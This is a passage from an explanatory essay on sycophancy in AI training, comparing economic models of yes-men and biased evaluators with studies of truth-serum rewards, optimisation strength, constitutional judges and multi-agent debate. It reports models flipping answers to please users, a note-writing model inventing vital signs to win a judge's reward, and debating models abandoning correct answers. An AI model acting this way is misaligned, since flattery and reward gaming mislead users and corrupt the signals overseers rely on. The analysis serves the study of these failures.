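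By the end of training, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion had fallen from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure had risen from 80% to 93%. Accuracy when the user gave no opinion fell by 2 percentage points. The table compares the method with several alternatives, showing changes in percentage points on the same 100 test questions.

| Training method | Uses correct answers | Change in answer flips | Change in accuracy under pressure |
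|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian Truth Serum | No | −19 | +13 |
| Answer score only | No | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | No | −14 | +11 |
| Peer Truth Serum | No | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | No | +11 | −13 |
| Robust version with a fixed total payment | No | 0 | −5 |
| Reward for correct answers | Yes | −18 | +17 |
| Wei and colleagues' synthetic data | Yes | −23 | +22 |

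The answer score failed when used alone, as the theory predicts, because nothing kept the predictions accurate. When asked for both an answer and a prediction, this model ended up giving the same answer whether or not the user had an opinion. Its flip rate was therefore zero, but its accuracy was close to that of a coin toss, which shows that a low flip rate is good only if accuracy stays high.

It is harder to explain why the prediction score alone reduced sycophancy. The theory gives no reason to expect this, because the score doesn't depend on the model's answer. The researchers suggest that telling the model in the instructions that it would earn more for answers that were more common than expected may have had some effect. Responses with the majority answer may also have tended to contain better predictions. The researchers tested neither explanation.

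The results for different peer-prediction methods also fit the theory poorly. The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum makes honesty an equilibrium in any group of three or more, whereas the original Bayesian Truth Serum guarantees it only in large groups. Yet neither robust version reduced sycophancy. Peer Truth Serum has a weaker guarantee and doesn't require predictions, but it worked almost as well as the original. It rewards a response for matching another, in inverse proportion to how common that answer has been in the past. The boss who paid 4 for an outcome with odds of 1 to 4 used the same principle.

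Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy falls because rarer answers earn a larger reward. The robust versions reward matching another response without correcting for how common the answer is, so they don't penalise a group that drifts towards the user's view. But they also score each response against only two others instead of all 64, which makes the reward much noisier. The noise alone might explain why they failed.

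The method looks less promising on other models. On the same true-or-false test, sycophancy changed little in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. It fell clearly in Phi-3 under one set of instructions, but the researchers had used the correct answers to choose which saved version to test. In longer conversations, all five models held their positions for more turns after training, but the improvement was statistically significant in only three. The researchers ran each experiment once.

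Training also took about 80 times as much computation as the synthetic-data method, mostly because the model had to write 64 responses to every question. Since the synthetic data worked slightly better, a developer who has correct answers would have little reason to choose the Bayesian Truth Serum. It makes more sense for questions that nobody can answer, but the researchers tested it only on questions with a fixed set of possible answers.

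### One model is not a crowd

Prelec's method scores people with different experiences, while the 64 responses come from the same model and the same request. The responses may follow different lines of reasoning, but they share the model's gaps in knowledge. Comparing them would show how confident the model is in an answer, but wouldn't reveal an error it learned in training.

Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward pushes a model towards its own belief, whether or not that belief is correct. Accuracy rose in their experiment because SmolLM3 usually answered correctly when nobody pressed it. The gain would be smaller on difficult questions, and accuracy could fall on questions that users answer better than the model.

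Suppose a model believes a common medical myth and would repeat it in 90% of its responses to a neutral question. A doctor then tells it the myth is false. By the theory's definition, repeating the myth is honest and accepting the doctor's correction is sycophantic. The flip rate has the same fault because it counts every changed answer, including a change from wrong to right.

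## Do weaker incentives, written rules or competing advisers help?

An organisation that can't check its advisers' answers could still make less depend on the evaluator's opinion by reducing the reward, replacing some of the evaluator's judgment with written rules, or asking several advisers.

### When money depends on a rating

Prendergast and Topel study bias in the evaluator instead of the adviser. A supervisor's rating of a worker affects the worker's pay. The supervisor likes some workers more than others and cares what each one earns. The firm has its own rough measure of the worker's performance, and fines the supervisor if the rating is far from that measure.

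Suppose each rating point adds $1,000 to a worker's pay, and the supervisor values every dollar a favourite earns at 20 cents. The supervisor pays a fine of $50 times the squared gap between the rating and the firm's measure. If the supervisor adds b points to an honest guess of that measure, the expected gain is 200b − 50b² dollars, which is highest at 2 points. If each rating point adds only $500 to pay, the supervisor gains most by adding 1 point, so halving the incentive halves the inflation and cuts the favourite's undeserved pay from $2,000 to $500.

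In Prendergast's model, the firm avoids incentive pay because it slants the worker's report. In Prendergast and Topel's model, incentive pay slants the supervisor's rating instead. Their firm also uses ratings to assign workers to jobs, so inflated ratings put people in the wrong ones. It may therefore tie pay less closely to ratings, or use them only for feedback and job assignments. Prendergast and Topel cite several studies in which supervisors distorted ratings more when money was at stake, including one of Navy supervisors.

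A larger fine would also reduce favouritism, but any fine makes the supervisor a yes man, because the supervisor avoids the fine by guessing what the firm already thinks. Suppose workers' talents vary as much as the errors in the supervisor's observations. A worker who seems 10 points better than expected then gets a rating only 5 points above expectations. To give workers the same reason to try hard, the firm has to double the pay for each rating point, which doubles the favouritism.

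Prendergast and Topel find that, even with favouritism, a firm should keep incentives as they are or strengthen them if it can charge supervisors the right price for their power over subordinates' pay. Supervisors may enjoy this power enough to accept a lower salary in return.

In *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, Rusinowska and Vergopoulos study a manager who favours workers for reasons unrelated to what they say, and workers who conform to the manager's opinion. They show that the favouritism and the conformity affect each other.

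### Optimising less hard

A person paid to compare chatbot answers usually gains nothing if a particular answer wins, so weakening the chatbot's incentive to earn reward wouldn't make raters more honest. But it would limit how far the chatbot moves towards their mistakes. Developers can weaken this incentive by choosing a smaller β, which sets how strongly training pushes for reward.

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect in a simple case. A user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question, and Qwen3.8-27B had to choose between that answer and the right one. The model also received a factual note supporting the right answer, so it chose the wrong one only 3.1% of the time. A second copy of the model acted as the judge and was instructed to reward agreement with the user. The researchers applied the reweighting formula to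 the model's probabilities without training any weights.

The second column of the table shows the error rate for each β. The other columns show what happened when the researchers first checked 64 answers and corrected the judge's scores for them.

| β | No answers checked | 64 of the model's ordinary answers checked | 64 answers from envelope sampling checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
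| 2 | 12.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 37.7% | 37.4% | 20.3% |
| 8 | 89.5% | 87.3% | 47.3% |

A single reward gap of about 0.75 roughly reproduces the second column. The judge's bias is the same in every row, but it doubles the error rate at β = 1 and makes the model almost always wrong at β = 8. The researchers created this bias themselves, so the experiment shows how much damage a biased judge can do but can't show how common such judges are.

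This test had only two possible answers, so it couldn't measure how much usefulness is lost by lowering β, but the formula gives a rough idea. Suppose the judge also prefers clear answers by a reward gap of 1, and half of the model's answers are clear before training. Training would make 98% of answers clear at β = 4, compared with 73% at β = 1. Lowering β from 4 to 1 would prevent most of the sycophantic errors but leave more than a quarter of answers unclear.

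Correcting the judge can work better than restraint, if developers check the right answers. Wrong answers are rare before training, so developers who check ordinary answers seldom find the wrong ones that the judge overrates. Envelope sampling starts with the answers the model would give after being optimised against the current judge, and gives extra weight to those that would still be rare. With 256 checks at β = 4, it reduced the error rate to 2.1%, compared with 33.5% for checks on ordinary answers. Restraint alone achieves 6.4% at β = 1. Checking the optimised model's answers without the extra weighting worked almost as well as envelope sampling, at 4.8%.

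The researchers also trained a small model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge scored notes for completeness, including whether they recorded vital signs such as blood pressure. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight checked notes. The table shows the results after the longest training run.

| Source of the eight checked notes | Notes with at least three invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
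|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| The model's ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

With the poorly corrected judge, training made the notes worse, so restraining it would not have lowered their overall quality. With the better judge, restraining it would have meant losing a very small improvement. A stronger language model rated the notes' quality, and doctors might rate them differently.

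Optimising less strongly for the reward can't remove sycophancy that the model had before it was trained on that reward. Most of Tülu 3's tendency to side with users came from earlier training, and even β = 0 would have left that part in place. Weaker optimisation can also backfire if the highest-scoring answers are excellent corrections, because stronger optimisation would then make agreement rarer.

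### Why a firm may ignore good evidence

Firms often base pay and promotion on fixed rules that leave out relevant information. Prendergast and Topel mention an American economics department that grants tenure to people with six refereed articles, at least one in a top-five journal. Senior colleagues' opinions of the research count for little. The department can make mistakes this way, but a colleague who dislikes a candidate can't change the number of articles.

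Suppose a firm bases pay on a weighted average of a supervisor's rating and an objective measure. The rating's error variance is 1 and the objective measure's is 4. If supervisors had no favourites, the firm would minimise the error in pay by giving the rating 80% of the weight. But supervisors distort ratings more when ratings carry more weight. Suppose this adds an error variance of 4 times the square of the rating's weight.

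| Weight on the rating | Error in pay without favouritism | Error in pay with favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 2.44 |
| 65% | 0.91 | 1.63 |
| 54% | 1.14 | 1.48 |
| 0% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The firm does best by promising to give the rating a weight of 54%. Once supervisors have submitted ratings under that rule, the ratings are accurate enough to justify a weight of 65%, so the firm will be tempted to break its promise. If supervisors expected this, they would distort their ratings more. Prendergast and Topel call this kind of commitment bureaucracy. The firm commits to a rule that will look wasteful once the ratings are in, because the commitment leads supervisors to distort them less.

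The rule helps only if the objective measure is hard to manipulate and reasonably accurate. A developer could similarly give more weight to mathematics problems with known answers than to raters' opinions, but this would do little to teach an adviser how to answer someone who has quarrelled with a friend.

### Written principles applied by a model

In one common method, developers write rules for a chatbot, often called a constitution, and a language model uses them to compare the chatbot's answers. This removes human raters' preferences from the comparison, but the model has to interpret the rules and has its own biases.

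AI evaluators can be more biased towards sycophancy than people are. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language models acting as evaluators preferred answers altered to be more sycophantic about 75–85% of the time, while humans preferred them about half the time. If an AI rater preferred agreement with false beliefs 80% of the time, the reward gap would be about 1.4. A chatbot that agreed with such beliefs in 30% of its answers would agree in 63% after training at β = 1.

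Reward models also differ greatly in how often they accept wrong suggestions. When Fein and colleagues tested two sizes of the same reward model, the larger one accepted fewer on all four sets of questions. On mathematics, the rate was 25% for the larger model and 60% for the smaller one. Shapira and colleagues found no such benefit from size, so developers would need to test each reward model.

Written rules against sycophancy may not be enough to prevent it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, had a language model turn the constitution for Anthropic's Claude into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. Gemma 3 12B then scored answers on the relevant criteria and used the constitution to rank the same answers. The researchers calculated how much weight each criterion needed to reproduce the rankings. The reward built from these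 weights favoured sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it.

Splitting the reward into separate criteria revealed this bias and let the researchers replace the reward for sycophancy with a penalty. Training with the penalty made models much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics left out of training, but some sensitivity remained.

An answer that agrees with the user may be right, so the penalty needed a clear test for sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues had the grader compare each answer with new answers to the same request with the user's opinion removed. This leaves the grader less room for interpretation than an instruction to avoid sycophancy. But if the removed opinion contained real evidence, the test could penalise a model for using it.

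Rules also fail when they reward the wrong thing. In one clinical conversation used by Dandapanthula and colleagues, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal, but the model's note gave a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other invented measurements. The judge, following its checklist, gave the note full marks because it included vital signs. The rewritten instructions gave credit only for measurements mentioned in the conversation.

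### Rivals for one promotion

Competition for promotion can discourage employees from speaking up. *Yes-Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins, 2007), an earlier version of the tournament model mentioned above, explains that employees become yes men when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little further information arrives before the promotion.

A simplified example shows why. Two employees each recommend one of two investments, A or B, to a boss who believes A is better. One employee recommends A. The other has evidence that gives B a 60% chance of being better. The boss has only a 20% chance of learning which was better before she has to promote one of them. If she doesn't find out, she will promote whoever agreed with her, since she thinks that person is more likely to be right.

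If the second employee recommends B, the chance of promotion is 0.20 × 0.60 = 12%. Recommending A makes the employees equal, so the chance is 50%. The honest recommendation, B, would give the employee the better chance only if the boss had at least an 83% chance of learning the result. A separate bonus for each correct recommendation would work better, because the firm could pay the bonus only after learning the result. The employee would then have a 12% chance of a bonus for recommending B and an 8% chance for recommending A. A promotion creates more conformity because the firm has to promote someone even when it has no evidence about who was right.

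Nyman and Cummins suggest several remedies, including individual contracts and a committee of evaluators, which reduces the influence of any one supervisor's opinion. They also suggest a larger prize, the reverse of Prendergast and Topel's advice. A larger prize may lead employees to collect better information, but it could also make a biased supervisor's favouritism more harmful.

Preference-based training creates a similar contest, because a rater must choose between two answers, usually before learning whether either is right. In Chatbot Arena, where the answers usually come from different models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for more agreeable answers rose from 7.8 percentage points when the user's claim had low stakes to 16.3 points when the stakes were high. In Anthropic's data, where paid workers played the user, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points. These figures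 include agreement with valid claims, so they don't show how much of the preference was a mistake.

Competition between companies may also encourage chatbots to agree with users. Cummins and Nyman (2002) show in *The Dark Side of Competitive Pressure* that competing firms may refuse to act on information that is unpopular with customers, particularly when they know only a little more than their customers. A chatbot company might therefore hesitate to release a more candid model if users could easily switch to a flattering rival. Competing newspapers can restrain one another by revealing the truth, but a rival chatbot's answer won't correct a flattering one if the user can't tell which is right.

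### Advice behind closed doors

Advisers can also cooperate without competing for a single prize. In *Secret Sequential Advice*, Bag and Sharma (2016) consider two experts who advise a decision maker in turn, the second after hearing the first's recommendation. Both want the public to think they are able, and the truth eventually comes out. The public learns who recommended what if the meeting is open, but only the final decision if it is closed.

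Suppose options A and B are equally likely to be right. Each expert is equally likely to be able, with signals that are 90% accurate, or weak, with signals that are 60% accurate, and knows which. The first expert recommends A, which raises the chance that A is right to 75%. The second expert's signal points to B. If the second expert is able, they give A a 25% chance of being right; if weak, they give it 67%. The decision maker would therefore benefit if able experts recommended B and weak ones repeated A.

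This can't last in an open meeting, because if only able experts contradicted the first recommendation, doing so would prove their ability even when they were wrong, and weak experts would start contradicting it too. In a closed meeting, the public sees only whether the decision was right, so both kinds of expert want it to be right. In this example, the decision is right 82.5% of the time, compared with 75% if the decision maker relied on the first expert alone. A decision maker who knew both experts' signals and abilities would do no better.

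Bag and Sharma conclude that closed meetings lead to decisions at least as good as those from open meetings. If experts are accurate enough on average, the second expert affects the decision only when the meeting is closed. Closed meetings can be even more informative if experts are allowed to state how reliable their advice is, or to revise it after hearing each other.

But closed meetings can make things worse if nobody ever learns the truth. Bag and Sharma contrast their result with a model by Visser and Swank, in which the public sees only whether a committee carries out a project. The public takes a decision to go ahead as a sign that the experts agreed and were probably well informed, so a secretive committee has a reason to hide its doubts and go ahead. Making the discussion public removes that reason, because people can see the disagreement. Most preference-based training is closer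 to Visser and Swank's case, since raters seldom learn how advice turned out.

### Panels of language models

Asking several models can improve accuracy if they make different mistakes. If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 78% of the time. If two of them copy the third, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, although the answer will appear to have unanimous support.

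Debate can turn the first kind of panel into the second. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) tested groups of models on two question-answering benchmarks. Some groups without a judge were more accurate than one or two models, but all the arrangements had what the paper calls disagreement collapse, in which a disagreement fails to lead to the correct answer. Models sometimes abandoned correct answers to agree with the others. Adding a judge didn't reliably solve the problem. Judges with higher sycophancy scores had more disagreement collapse (a correlation of 0.64), which suggests that some copied the debaters' answers without properly evaluating the arguments.

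Copies of one model may do better without debating each other. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that letting each copy correct its own answer in isolation worked better than unguided debate. It also cites work by Wynn and colleagues in which debate lowered accuracy over time, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) describes earlier studies, outside formal debates, in which networks of AI models tended towards the same opinions and developed collective biases that no single model had. In simple mathematical models of opinion, each member moves towards an average of the others' views, so two members who start at 90% and 10% could both end at 50% without learning anything new. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence unless someone knows what the members thought beforehand.

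Consulting the models in private wouldn't stop them deferring to one another. Bag and Sharma's second expert still hears the first, and secrecy helps by removing the reward for looking competent in public. A language model in a debate may have no public reputation to protect but still defer out of habit, so hiding its recommendation from the user wouldn't change that habit. Developers would do better to hide each model's answer from the others and the user's opinion from all of them, then combine the answers. If they also want a debate, they can keep the first answers and check whether any later change came with new evidence.

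Even having models answer separately won't help much if they make the same errors, as copies of one model do. Models from different companies offer more protection, but only as far as their training differs, and many developers use other companies' chatbots to write their training data.
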